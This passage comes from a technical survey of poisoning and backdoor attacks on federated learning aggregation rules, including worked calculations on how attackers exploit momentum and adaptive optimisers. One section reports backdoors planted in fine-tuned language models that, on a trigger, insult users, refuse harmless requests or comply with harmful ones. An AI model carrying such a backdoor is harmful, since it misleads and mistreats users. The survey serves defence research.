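where $R$ is the number of honest clients. With nine honest clients and ten classes, this is 0.8$m$. Both distances are then proportional to $m$, provided that poisoned and honest clients have features of similar size.

"Comparable" is loose here, because the bounds still allow $A$ to be almost eight times ξ. But in the experiments, $A$ and ξ were close when each client held a single class.

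The table below shows the error floors for this very uneven case, in multiples of ξ². FABA repeatedly discards the gradient furthest from the average, and centred clipping limits how far each gradient can lie from a reference point. The figures omit constant factors, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Rule | Order of the error floor | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |
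| Trimmed mean | δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 4 |
| FABA | δ²ξ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | no guarantee above δ = 1/3 |
| Centred clipping | δξ² | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Lower limit for any method | δ²ξ² | 0.01 | 0.16 |

At δ = 0.1 the first three rules are about equal. At δ = 0.4 the trimmed mean has to drop the largest 40% and the smallest 40% of the values for each parameter. This leaves only a fifth of the values and discards many from honest clients.

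Which guarantee is better depends on how close $A$ is to ξ. The two floors have the same constants, so plain averaging can be compared with the best robust rule possible under Peng and colleagues' definition. With 10% of clients poisoned, averaging has the better guarantee only if $A$ is less than 1.25ξ. With 40% poisoned, the threshold is 2.5ξ. On mildly skewed data, where ξ is smaller, the robust rule may well have the better guarantee.

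#### The experiments with ten clients

Peng and colleagues found the same dependence on skew when they trained classifiers with ten clients, one of them poisoned. The poisoned client either reversed the order of the labels or changed each label to the class with the lowest probability under the current model. They divided the data in three ways: IID, a mild skew at α = 1, and one class per client.

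On IID data, plain averaging was visibly less accurate than the robust rules when the model was a softmax classifier for MNIST. With small neural networks, nearly all the rules did about equally well. At α = 1 the results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging, FABA and LFighter (a defence designed for label flipping) were close to the accuracy without an attack, while the trimmed mean did worse. With one class per client, plain averaging was the most accurate in every test, though no rule matched the accuracy without an attack. In that split, the poisoned client was the only source of one class, so the server could not have learned that class from the other clients even if it had known which client was the attacker.

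A finer-grained test on MNIST varied both the skew and the share of labels that the poisoned client flipped. At α = 0.01, plain averaging did best for every share, including zero. Since there was no attack at zero, part of averaging's advantage comes from using all the honest data. Krum has low accuracy on non-IID data without attackers for the same reason, because it leaves some honest data out.

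The theorem covers only one gradient step per round, whereas FedAvg clients usually take many. Each step has a bounded length, so a label flipper's update remains finite after several steps, but it grows with the number of steps. Honest clients also drift towards their own optima, so $\delta^2A^2$ no longer describes the error floor. The analysis also assumes that every client has the same number of examples, so it doesn't cover clients that report false counts.

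The theorem also does not cover backdoors, because it measures error on the honest clients' data, which contain no triggers. A model could have no error on those data and still give the attacker's label for every triggered input.

### The 2021 study of production systems

In practice, attackers may control so few clients that the server rarely selects one. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued this in 2021 about systems that train on thousands to billions of devices. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoners and 0.01% for model poisoners, who have to break into each device. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost about $2.5 million at their estimate of about $25 each, not counting the work of unlocking and running them.

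They then measured how much such attackers could harm plain averaging. Their data poisoners trained on very large datasets with flipped labels, and their model poisoners sent enormous updates.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

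The paper gives conflicting figures for FEMNIST. Its introduction reports a loss of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, but its results section reports losses of about 5 and 2, respectively.

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in production. The figures for data poisoning support this conclusion, at least against untargeted attacks. For model poisoning, the conclusion depends heavily on how they measured accuracy. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that climbs to 82.9% and is then destroyed still scores 82.9%. They also observe that under plain averaging, learning stops once the server selects a single model poisoner. The score is therefore relevant to an operator who notices the collapse and restores an earlier copy of the model, but it understates the damage for anyone else.

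The result also depends on how many clients the server samples. In the experiments, it sampled 25 to 50 per round. With 50 clients per round and 0.01% of the population compromised, about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Production systems can sample up to 5,000 clients per round, according to the same paper, and 39% of those rounds would include an attacker at the same compromise rate. Random sampling makes attacks less frequent but doesn't limit the damage in rounds that include an attacker.

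Norm clipping, a simple change to the server, kept the loss of accuracy below one point on all three datasets with up to 1% of clients compromised. The server's workload remained proportional to the number of parameters, as it is for averaging. The production study therefore supports using defences that need little computation more strongly than it supports using none.

Later work disputes the assumption that model poisoners must be so rare. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that malware could poison updates on each infected phone independently, so the attacker would not need to coordinate the devices.

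### What 2026 studies find

Neither Peng and colleagues nor Shejwalkar and colleagues examined backdoors, which are the main subject of the 2026 measurements of plain FedAvg. How well FedAvg resists poisoning matters in practice because all nine industrial platforms listed in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offer it, and seven of them offer no protection against poisoning.

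#### Label flipping and backdoors on the same clients

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) compared the two kinds of data poisoning directly in *Federated Art Chase*. They started with an image classifier that was 97.5% accurate on ten classes of simple sketches, then used FedAvg to continue training only its last layer for 50 rounds across ten clients with non-IID data. In the label-flipping attack, malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the backdoor attack, they added a small white pattern to 20% of their images and labelled those images as donuts. The attack success rates exclude images that were originally donuts.

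| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Share of all training images with the trigger | Triggered images classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

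Three clients that flipped labels did more damage than five because they happened to hold most of the circles. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that FedAvg here approximately fits the pooled data of all clients, so the model classifies circles as donuts only when most circles are mislabeled. When half the clients, with half the total weight, flipped labels but held only a fifth of the circles, they had no effect.

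Under label flipping, non-IID data therefore make plain averaging compare better with robust rules, as Peng and colleagues showed, but they also let a few clients hold most of a class's examples. The resulting damage barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by only about one point with three label flippers, even though one circle in eight was misclassified.

The backdoor needed far less data. Three clients whose triggered images made up 6.8% of the training set reached a 21.9% success rate. Honest clients' circle images contradict a flipped label, but honest clients have no triggered images, so every triggered image in the pooled data carries the attacker's label. At the end of training, clean accuracy was at most 0.8 points lower than without an attack. These results probably understate the threat, because success rates were still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds, and training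 only the last layer had made the attack harder. However, each row comes from a single run with a different set of malicious clients.

FLTrust changes the properties of the average that helped the attacker. It ignores sample counts, rescales all updates to the same length and gives less weight to those that disagree with the server's own update. With the same clients, five of them malicious, FLTrust lowered backdoor success from 31.3% to 4.0% without ever excluding a client. The malicious clients' share of the weight fell from 50.1% to 26.6%.

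#### Backdoors when the server samples clients

The ten sketch clients took part in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues instead had the server pick ten of 100 clients at random each round. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and none magnified its updates. With one malicious client, a tenth of rounds include it, and with ten, about two-thirds of rounds include at least one. Many earlier attacks assumed a fixed number of malicious clients in every round. Under random selection, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have at least four among the ten selected in 99% of rounds.

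They tested six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables, with a mild label skew (α = 0.9), slow devices and dropped connections. To avoid relying on a lucky final round, they averaged success over the last tenth of training. Under idealised conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under the more realistic conditions, results depended on the dataset:

- On photographs and on two text datasets, several attacks still succeeded often.
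- On hospital records, an attack that uses rare inputs as its trigger kept working, while three others had much lower success rates.
- On shopping records, model replacement without magnification was largely ineffective. An attack that splits its trigger among several clients did well at one attacker share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point.

Adding attackers did not always make the attack more successful. The study varied data skew, device speed and connection failures together, so we cannot isolate how much non-IID data contributed to the weaker attacks. The results still show that plain averaging is vulnerable to backdoors even when there are few attackers and the server picks them at random.

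#### Language models

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested FedAvg on fine-tuning language models with about seven billion parameters. Four of the ten clients were malicious. They poisoned half their data and multiplied their updates by 1.2, so the attack combined data and model poisoning. Each trigger was a word or phrase in the prompt. The rates below are averages over five attacks on LLaMA-2.

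| Behaviour the attacker wants | How often without the trigger | How often with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting answers | 1% | 68% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.4% | 61% |
| Wrong sentiment labels for film reviews | 45% | 72% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 44% | 47% |

The first two rows show clear backdoors. In the last row the trigger makes almost no difference, so the 47% mostly reflects a model that complies with harmful requests even without it. Other models were less susceptible to some attacks. The average for insulting answers was 34% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Mistral.

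In a separate test, the average success rate fell from 38% with three malicious clients to 16% with two and 10% with one. Results for individual attacks were erratic, and one attack succeeded 36% of the time with two malicious clients but only 4% with three. It is also doubtful whether the attacks left normal behaviour intact. The paper reports that FedAvg's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 256,000 on ordinary text. A working model of this size would normally score below 100.

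The paper also tested whether data skew affects FedAvg's vulnerability by giving clients different mixes of short and long texts. It states that skew strengthens backdoors, but average attack success was lowest on the most skewed data: 56% at α = 0.1, 62% at α = 0.5, 68% at α = 10, 73% at α = 100 and 66% on IID data. Most of the gap between α = 0.1 and IID data comes from one attack, which uses several alternative triggers and whose success rate fell from 50% on IID data to 6% at α = 0.1. The other four attacks succeeded about as often at α = 0.1 (68% on average) as on IID data (70%).

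## Server learning rate, momentum and adaptive steps

FedAvg adds the clients' average update to the global model in full. Several variants compute the same average but change how far the server moves the model in response. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (Reddi, Charles and colleagues, 2020) puts these variants into one framework, in which the server treats the average update $\Delta_t$ as an estimate of the direction that lowers the loss and passes it to a standard optimiser.

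With any of these variants, one client can still move the average to any value. The variants differ in how a poisoned average affects the model. A low server learning rate slows both poisoning and learning from honest clients. Momentum carries a poisoned update into later rounds. The adaptive methods FedAdam and FedYogi limit the immediate change to the model, but a single poisoned round can stop it from learning for more than a thousand rounds.

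### A smaller server step

With a server learning rate η, the global model changes by

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\Delta_t$$

FedAvg uses a server learning rate of η = 1. According to Reddi and colleagues' analysis, tuning η together with the clients' learning rate can reduce the effect of non-IID data but not remove it.

A server learning rate (η) of 0.1 makes every client's contribution ten times smaller than a rate of 1 does, so the balance between malicious and honest clients stays the same. A model poisoner can undo the reduction by sending a larger update. With ten equally weighted clients, an attacker who wants to replace the global model must scale its update by 10 at η = 1 and by 100 at η = 0.1.

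A data poisoner who trains normally cannot compensate in this way, so a low rate delays the attack. Suppose that at η = 1, each attack round closes 5% of the remaining gap to a complete backdoor, and each honest round afterwards removes 5% of the backdoor that is left. Suppose also that both percentages shrink in proportion to η.

| | η = 1 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor strength after a 30-round attack | 79% | 14% |
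| Backdoor strength after a 300-round attack | almost 100% | 78% |
| Honest rounds needed to halve it | 14 | 139 |

The low server learning rate helps against a brief attack, but it helps little against a long one and makes the resulting backdoor last ten times longer. It also slows ordinary learning by a factor of ten.

### BackFed's two guidelines

*BackFed* measured this trade-off. Its CIFAR-10 experiments start from a model that honest clients trained for 2,000 rounds, to 74% accuracy. The data is split among 100 clients at α = 0.5, and the server picks ten clients at random each round and weights all clients equally. The attacker controls ten of the 100 clients and poisons 20 of the 64 images in every training batch. The attack stops after 300 rounds, and honest training continues for another 300 to show how long the backdoor lasts.

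With plain averaging, a higher server learning rate made a fixed-trigger backdoor more successful during the attack, but the model recovered faster afterwards. A rate of 0.1 slowed convergence and made the backdoor last longer. The first version of the paper, from 2025, therefore recommended a compromise rate of 0.4 to 0.6. The revised version recommends a low rate and a large pool of clients from which the server selects only a few per round.

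Recovery is also faster when clients, rather than the server, take larger steps. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) tested four backdoor attacks that began near convergence and found that a higher learning rate at honest clients made the backdoor much easier to unlearn. A low server rate therefore makes sense only if the operator worries more about short attacks than about persistent backdoors.

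The server learning rate can also distort comparisons between defences. Over the last 30 attack rounds of BackFed's main CIFAR-10 test, the fixed-trigger attack succeeded on average 58% of the time under plain averaging and 83% under the trimmed mean. After the attack, however, success stayed above 50% for 263 rounds under plain averaging and only 20 under the trimmed mean. A low server rate would produce a weaker but longer-lasting backdoor. BackFed used a rate of 0.1 for defences that have one, so if plain averaging ran at 0.1 and the trimmed mean took full steps, part of the difference may come from the server rate rather than the aggregation rule.

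The guideline about client pools depends on what limits the attacker. As *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* points out, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, the one for drawing without replacement. That gives the following figures:

| Clients in the pool | Malicious clients | Selected per round | Rounds with at least one attacker | Weight of one attacker in a round |
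|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 65% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 65% | 10% |

A larger pool helps if the attacker has a fixed number of devices, but not if that number grows with the pool. Selecting fewer clients makes malicious rounds rarer, but gives each attacker more weight when the server picks it. Rarer malicious rounds help against backdoors because the honest rounds in between weaken the backdoor. A low server learning rate makes those honest rounds less effective, so the two guidelines partly work against each other.

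In Hsu and colleagues' experiments on non-IID data, selecting only a small share of the clients per round also made it hard for training to converge within 10,000 rounds.

### Momentum

Hsu and colleagues proposed server momentum, or FedAvgM, to improve learning on non-IID data. When each round's clients hold only a few classes, the average update swings from round to round, and a running total of past averages dampens the swings:

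$$u_t=\beta u_{t-1}+\Delta_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+u_t$$

In the most skewed settings, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 30.1% to 76.9%.

The same running total carries a poisoned update into later rounds. If an attacker adds $P$ to the average in one round, the model moves by $P$ in that round, $\beta P$ in the next, $\beta^2P$ in the one after, and so on. These movements add up to $P/(1-\beta)$. At $\beta = 0.9$ the sum is $10P$, and nine-tenths of it arrives after the attacker's round. At $\beta = 0.99$ it is $100P$, and half is still to come after 69 rounds. Hsu and colleagues used Nesterov momentum, which applies the first two movements together in the attacker's round but gives the same sum.

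An operator who discovers an attack and restores an earlier model must therefore also restore the earlier $u$. Otherwise the server will keep applying the poisoned update to the restored model.

Momentum magnifies honest and malicious updates by the same factor, so it doesn't in itself favour the attacker. But it can remove the need for a conspicuously large update. For example, with ten equally weighted clients and β = 0.9, a malicious client can send $X-w_t$, the unmagnified update towards a backdoored model $X$. Averaging divides the update by ten and momentum eventually multiplies it by ten, so the model reaches $X$ unless honest updates push it back. Hsu and colleagues also had to combine high momentum with a low client learning rate to keep training from diverging. The low rate shrinks honest updates, but a malicious client can ignore it.

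### FedAdam and FedYogi

FedAvg and FedAvgM use the same step size for every parameter. This is a poor fit for language data, where parameters tied to rare words seldom receive a useful update. Reddi and colleagues' adaptive methods give each parameter its own step size, based on how large its recent updates were. FedAdam computes, separately for each parameter,

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\Delta_t$$

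$$v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\Delta_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\tau}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the updates, $v$ is a running average of their squares (the second-moment estimate), and $τ$ is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero.

The gains were largest on text from the programming forum Stack Overflow. No clients were malicious in these experiments.

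| Task and measure | FedAvg | FedAvgM | FedAdam | FedYogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 72.8% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 78.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), accuracy | 44.7% | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Stack Overflow, next-word accuracy | 19.5% | 23.8% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Stack Overflow, correct tags found in the top five guesses | 30.0% | 36.9% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

*Client-Centric Federated Adaptive Optimization* (2025) says that adaptive methods mitigate client drift. Reddi and colleagues were more cautious. They focused on the lack of per-parameter step sizes and suggested that corrections like SCAFFOLD's may also be needed when client data differ greatly.

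#### A limited jump

Consider one parameter under FedAdam, with Reddi and colleagues' settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and τ = 0.001. The honest average has been +1 for so long that $m$ and $v$ have both settled at 1, and the parameter moves by about η per round. In one round an attacker then makes the average $M$ = 10,000. With ten equally weighted clients, it has to send about 100,000. The server computes

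$$m=0.9+0.1\times10{,}000=1{,}000.9$$

$$v=0.99+0.01\times10{,}000^2\approx1{,}000{,}001$$

and the parameter moves by 1,000.9η/1,000, or almost exactly η. With FedAvg's rule and the same η, it would have moved by 10,000η.

A larger $M$ would hardly change the result, because it raises $m$ and $\sqrt v$ in the same proportion. The limit for one round is $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the server learning rate. This factor is 1 for these settings and would be 3.2 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

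The poisoned value also stays in $m$ and keeps moving the parameter in later rounds. It fades from $m$ by 10% per round, while $\sqrt v$ falls by only 0.5%, so the steps add up to about 10.5η, or about as far as the parameter would move in ten normal rounds.

#### A long stall

The damage from the inflated $v$ lasts much longer. After $k$ further honest rounds,

$$v\approx1+1{,}000{,}000\times0.99^k$$

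and honest updates move the parameter at $1/\sqrt v$ of their normal speed.

| Honest rounds since the attack | Speed of honest learning |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 500 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 15% |
| 1,266 | 50% |
| 1,375 | 71% |
| 1,519 | 90% |

The poisoned part of $v$ takes ln(1,000,000)/−ln(0.99) ≈ 1,375 rounds to shrink to the size of the honest part, so the stall lasts roughly 1,400 rounds. Reddi and colleagues trained their text models for a total of 1,500 rounds. Each tenfold increase in $M$ lengthens the stall by about 458 rounds. If $M$ were 10²⁰, its square would be too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Unless the server checked for this, $v$ would become infinite and the parameter would never move again.

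The calculation assumes one poisoned round, no clipping and a constant honest average. If honest updates fluctuate in sign, the parameter moves less even without the attack, but the attack slows it by the same factor. The scale of honest updates doesn't matter as long as they are much larger than τ, so $M$ is effectively the ratio of the poisoned average to an honest one. Norm clipping before averaging would prevent the stall. In this example, clipping each update at 10 would limit the average to 1.9 and $v$ to 1.03.

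Without clipping, an attacker that returns can also steer the model, so the limit on each jump gives little protection. If the attacker takes part in one round in 200, it moves the parameter by almost 10η in its chosen direction each time. Between attacks, honest clients that keep sending +1 move it by only about a third of η, because $v$ never recovers.

FedYogi behaves worse in this example. Its second-moment estimate is

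$$v_t=v_{t-1}-(1-\beta_2)\,\Delta_t^2\,\mathrm{sign}(v_{t-1}-\Delta_t^2)$$

The poisoned round again raises $v$ to about a million. Afterwards, each honest update of size 1 lowers $v$ by 0.01, so it takes about 100 million rounds to return to 2. In FedAdagrad, a third method from the same paper, $v$ only grows, so the parameter never recovers.

Reddi and colleagues' convergence theorems don't rule any of this out, because they assume that every client's gradients stay below a fixed bound, and a Byzantine client can send gradients that exceed it.

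#### Small updates to quiet parameters

Adaptive steps can also amplify a subtle attack. If honest clients rarely update a parameter, its $v$ is close to zero. A poisoned average of 0.01 then gives $m$ = 0.001 and $\sqrt v$ = 0.001, and with τ = 0.001 the parameter moves by 0.5η, where η is the server learning rate. Adding the same 0.01 to the average of a parameter with $v$ = 1 would contribute only 0.001η, 500 times less.

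FedAdam is meant to do this for honest clients who use rare words. The formula implies that a data poisoner whose trigger is a rare word could benefit in the same way, without sending an unusually large update. How much this would help a real backdoor is an open question.

### Designed defences and missing tests

A server can also adjust its step for each parameter as a deliberate defence. *Defending Against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel, 2021) proposed a rule based on the signs of the clients' updates. If too few clients agree on a parameter's direction, the server moves that parameter in the opposite direction to the combined update.

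In BackFed's tests on FEMNIST, this rule cut the success rate of the fixed-trigger attack from 65% to 0.2%. But even without an attack, it reduced the model's accuracy to 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Non-IID data probably contribute to this loss, because updates from honest clients with different classes often differ in direction, which leads the server to reverse useful updates.

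Few studies appear to test FedAvgM, FedAdam and FedYogi directly under poisoning. BackFed implements 14 attacks and 17 defences, but its published results include none of these three methods. A useful test would need attacks both early in training and near convergence. A late attack that stalls FedAdam could look harmless because the model keeps the accuracy it already has. The stall would also preserve any backdoor planted earlier, because honest updates could no longer remove it.

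## FedProx and its penalty on distance from the global model

Unlike FedAvgM and FedAdam, which change the server's step, FedProx changes how clients train. Its penalty on distance from the global model restrains only clients that apply it. If an attacker skips the penalty, honest clients counteract the attack less than they would under FedAvg. In the worked example below, the model ends up almost twice as far from the honest optimum as under FedAvg.

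### The local objective

In round $t$, each selected client tries to minimise

$$h_k(w;w_t)=F_k(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on the client's own data, $w_t$ is the global model it received and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds $\mu(w-w_t)$ to the gradient, so it pulls the local model back towards $w_t$, and the pull grows with distance. At μ = 0, with the same amount of local training everywhere, FedProx is FedAvg.

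The server then averages the returned models. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust methods, lists FedProx among the methods that use plain averaging. One client that sends arbitrary numbers can therefore choose the result, unless the operator adds a defence at the server. Of the platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list as offering FedProx, IBM FL and Flower also offer Krum, a defence against poisoning, while Google's TensorFlow Federated offers none.

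A client can also gain influence by inflating its sample count. In the version that Li, Sahu and colleagues analyse, the server selects clients with probability proportional to their sample counts and weights them equally, so a client that inflates its count gets selected more often. In their experiments, the server selects clients uniformly and weights them by sample count, so the same client gets more weight when it is selected.

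FedProx has a second feature that could help against attackers. It accepts unfinished work from slow clients, whereas FedAvg, as Li, Sahu and colleagues ran it, drops them. In their harshest test, nine of the ten selected clients were slow, so FedAvg used only one client's update. If that client were malicious, it would have all the weight under FedAvg but only a tenth under FedProx, although the slow clients' updates might be small. This benefit doesn't depend on the penalty, since plain averaging would also have it if it accepted unfinished work.

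### What the convergence theorem assumes

Li, Sahu and colleagues prove that FedProx converges under three main assumptions:

- Every client's loss is smooth. Its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and any downward curvature is weaker than μ.
- Clients' gradients do not differ too much. Their average squared length is at most $B^2$ times the squared length of the overall gradient, except where the overall gradient is already small. $B$ is 1 when all clients have the same loss, and it grows as their data diverge.
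- Every selected client solves its penalised problem reasonably well. Local training shrinks the gradient of $h_k$ to at most γ times its starting length.

If μ, γ and the number of clients per round $K$ make a certain constant ρ positive, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_{t+1})]\le f(w_t)-\rho\,\|\nabla f(w_t)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the average of all clients' losses. Each round therefore lowers $f$ on average until its gradient is small. A positive ρ requires $\gamma B<1$ and $B<\sqrt K$. The theorem doesn't promise faster training than ordinary distributed gradient descent.

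The theorem treats every client as honest. A data poisoner who follows the procedure can satisfy every assumption, and the theorem then guarantees progress on $f$, which includes the loss on the poisoned data. A model poisoner breaks the third assumption because it need not solve any local problem. Even an attacker who trains normally but leaves out the penalty can break it. In the example below, such an attacker has $\gamma = 1$, and since $B$ is at least 1, the condition $\gamma B<1$ fails.

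*On Convergence of FedProx* (2022) aims to extend the method's convergence theory to losses that are not smooth and to remove the limit on how much clients may differ. The theory still assumes honest clients, and an attacker can ignore the prescribed local training.

### One poisoned client among ten

Suppose ten clients with equal weight train a model with one parameter, $w$. Client $k$ has the loss $\frac{a_k}{2}(w-c_k)^2$, which is lowest at $c_k$ and rises more steeply when the curvature $a_k$ is larger. The nine honest clients have $c_k = 0$, and the poisoned client has $c_k = 10$. Every client has $a_k = 1$ and solves its local problem exactly.

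Under FedAvg, each client returns its own optimum, so the average is (9 × 0 + 10)/10 = 1 in every round.

Under FedProx, the penalised loss is lowest where $a_k(w-c_k)+\mu(w-w_t)=0$. The client's update is therefore

$$\Delta_k=\frac{a_k}{a_k+\mu}\,(c_k-w_t)$$

With curvature 1 and μ = 1, each client moves halfway from the global model to its own optimum. The global model settles where the ten updates sum to zero, and that point depends on what the attacker does.

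If the attacker applies the penalty, all ten updates are half as long as under FedAvg. The model settles where −4.5$w$ + 0.5(10 − $w$) = 0, which again gives $w$ = 1. Starting from 0, it moves to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 in the first three rounds.

If the attacker ignores the penalty, it sends its full update, 10 − $w$, while the honest clients still send half of theirs. Then −4.5$w$ + 10 − $w$ = 0, so $w$ = 10/5.5 ≈ 1.82.

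If the attacker applies the penalty but its loss has curvature 4, it moves 4/5 of the way to its optimum. Then −4.5$w$ + 0.8(10 − $w$) = 0, so $w$ = 8/5.3 ≈ 1.51. In a linear regression, a data poisoner could quadruple the curvature and leave the optimum at 10 by doubling both its inputs and its labels.

| Method and attacker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
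| FedAvg | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FedProx, attacker applies the penalty | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |
| FedProx, attacker ignores the penalty | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| FedProx, attacker applies it but has curvature 4 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 1.51 |

A stronger penalty makes the last two cases worse:

| Attacker | μ = 0 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 9 | Limit for very large μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
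| Ignores the penalty | 1 | 1.09 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Applies it but has curvature 4 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 2.55 | 3.08 |

The limit in the second row, 40/13 ≈ 3.08, is the minimum of the average loss over all ten clients, including the attacker's steep loss. A method that corrects client drift should approach this point. FedAvg with exact local solutions gives every client's optimum the same influence, however steep its loss is, so client drift limits the attacker in this case.

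The penalties suggested in theory can be very strong. For convex losses, Li, Sahu and colleagues suggest a μ of about $6LB^2$. At $B$ = 5, this is 150$L$ and requires at least 100 clients per round. If a tenth of the clients in the example ignored a penalty of 150, the model would settle at 9.4.

The penalty also helps an attacker who sends arbitrary updates. To offset the nine honest clients and hold the model at 100, the attacker has to send an update of 900 every round under FedAvg, but only 450 under FedProx with μ = 1.

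Experiments with learning rates also suggest that holding back honest clients helps attackers. In *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, higher honest learning rates weakened backdoors during the attack as well as making them easier to unlearn. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.9 and 10% of clients malicious, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the attackers' highest success rate by 4 to 52 points, depending on the attack. One reason the paper gives is that larger honest updates have more influence on the global model. FedProx's penalty makes honest updates smaller, so it could help attackers who ignore it. The evidence is indirect, because a high learning rate can also help a model generalise.

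### Why a short experiment can mislead

In the second row of the first table, the poisoned client has moved the model only half as far after one round as it would under FedAvg. Someone who stopped the experiment there would conclude that FedProx halves the damage, but after five rounds the difference has almost disappeared. A stronger penalty makes the difference last longer. At μ = 9, a compliant attacker has moved the model only to 0.65 after ten rounds, though the model will still eventually reach 1.

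When all clients have the same curvature and apply the penalty, FedProx behaves exactly like FedAvg with a server learning rate of 1/(1 + μ). It therefore also slows recovery once the attacker leaves. FedAvg returns to 0 in one round, while FedProx with μ = 9 needs seven rounds to get halfway. But unlike the penalty, which clients apply themselves, a server learning rate also shrinks the update of an attacker who ignores instructions.

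A short test can also make FedProx look worse than it is. If an untargeted attack begins at the start of training, a slow method may have low accuracy simply because it has learned little. Experimenters would need to continue training until both attack success and ordinary accuracy level off.

### Two methods that limit a client's effect

#### Norm clipping

If the server clips each client's update to a maximum length $C$, one of ten equally weighted clients can move the model by at most $C/10$ per round, whatever it sends.

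In the example with FedAvg and $C$ = 2, the attacker's clipped update is +2 and the nine honest updates add up to −9$w$. The model settles at 2/9 ≈ 0.22 instead of 1, even if the attacker sends an update of a million. Adding FedProx's penalty with μ = 1 halves the honest updates but leaves the attacker's at 2, because even an attacker who applied the penalty would send an update above the limit. The model then settles at 0.44. To get back to 0.22, the operator would have to halve the clipping limit.

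Clipping limits the size of an update but doesn't detect a harmful direction. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) warns that clipping may miss poisoned updates that are similar in size to honest ones.

#### RSA

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, proposed a penalty that does limit Byzantine clients. Each client keeps its own model $x_i$, and the server keeps a model $x_0$. The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute differences between their parameters. Leaving aside a separate regularisation term, the server updates its model by

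$$x_0\leftarrow x_0-\eta\lambda\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(x_0-z_i)$$

where η is the step size and $z_i$ is whatever client $i$ sends. The sign is +1 or −1 for each parameter (or anything in between if the two values are equal). A client can therefore move a parameter by at most ηλ per step, whether it sends 10 or a million. The rule also ignores sample counts, so lying about them has no effect.

FedProx uses a squared penalty and relies on clients to apply it, so an attacker can leave it out. Even if the server applied this penalty in its update, the pull from client $i$ would be $\mu(z_i-x_0)$, which an attacker could make arbitrarily large. The absolute-value penalty produces a pull of fixed size, and the server applies it, so an attacker can't avoid it.

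In the ten-client example, the attacker pulls the model with strength $λ$ and the nine honest clients pull against it with a combined strength of $9w$, so the model settles near $w = λ/9$, or 0.11 when $λ = 1$.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that RSA's squared error falls to a floor of order $\lambda^2q^2$, where $q$ is the number of Byzantine clients. They assume strongly convex, smooth losses but allow clients' data to follow different distributions. Skewed data still weaken the guarantee. For all honest clients to agree on the right model, λ must be at least as large as the largest honest gradient at that model, measured in a suitable norm. That gradient grows as clients' data diverge, and a larger λ also gives each attacker more influence.

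The RSA experiments used MNIST with 20 clients, two for each digit. The Byzantine clients all copied one honest client's message. With eight Byzantine clients, four digits had no honest data, so the best possible accuracy was about 60%. RSA came close to that, while Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median all failed. However, λ was 0.5 in this experiment, 0.07 against four clients that reversed and enlarged their messages, and 0.01 against eight. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming could not tune λ this way. The tests also used a single-layer classifier and one local step per round, unlike typical FedProx training.

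### FedProx under attack

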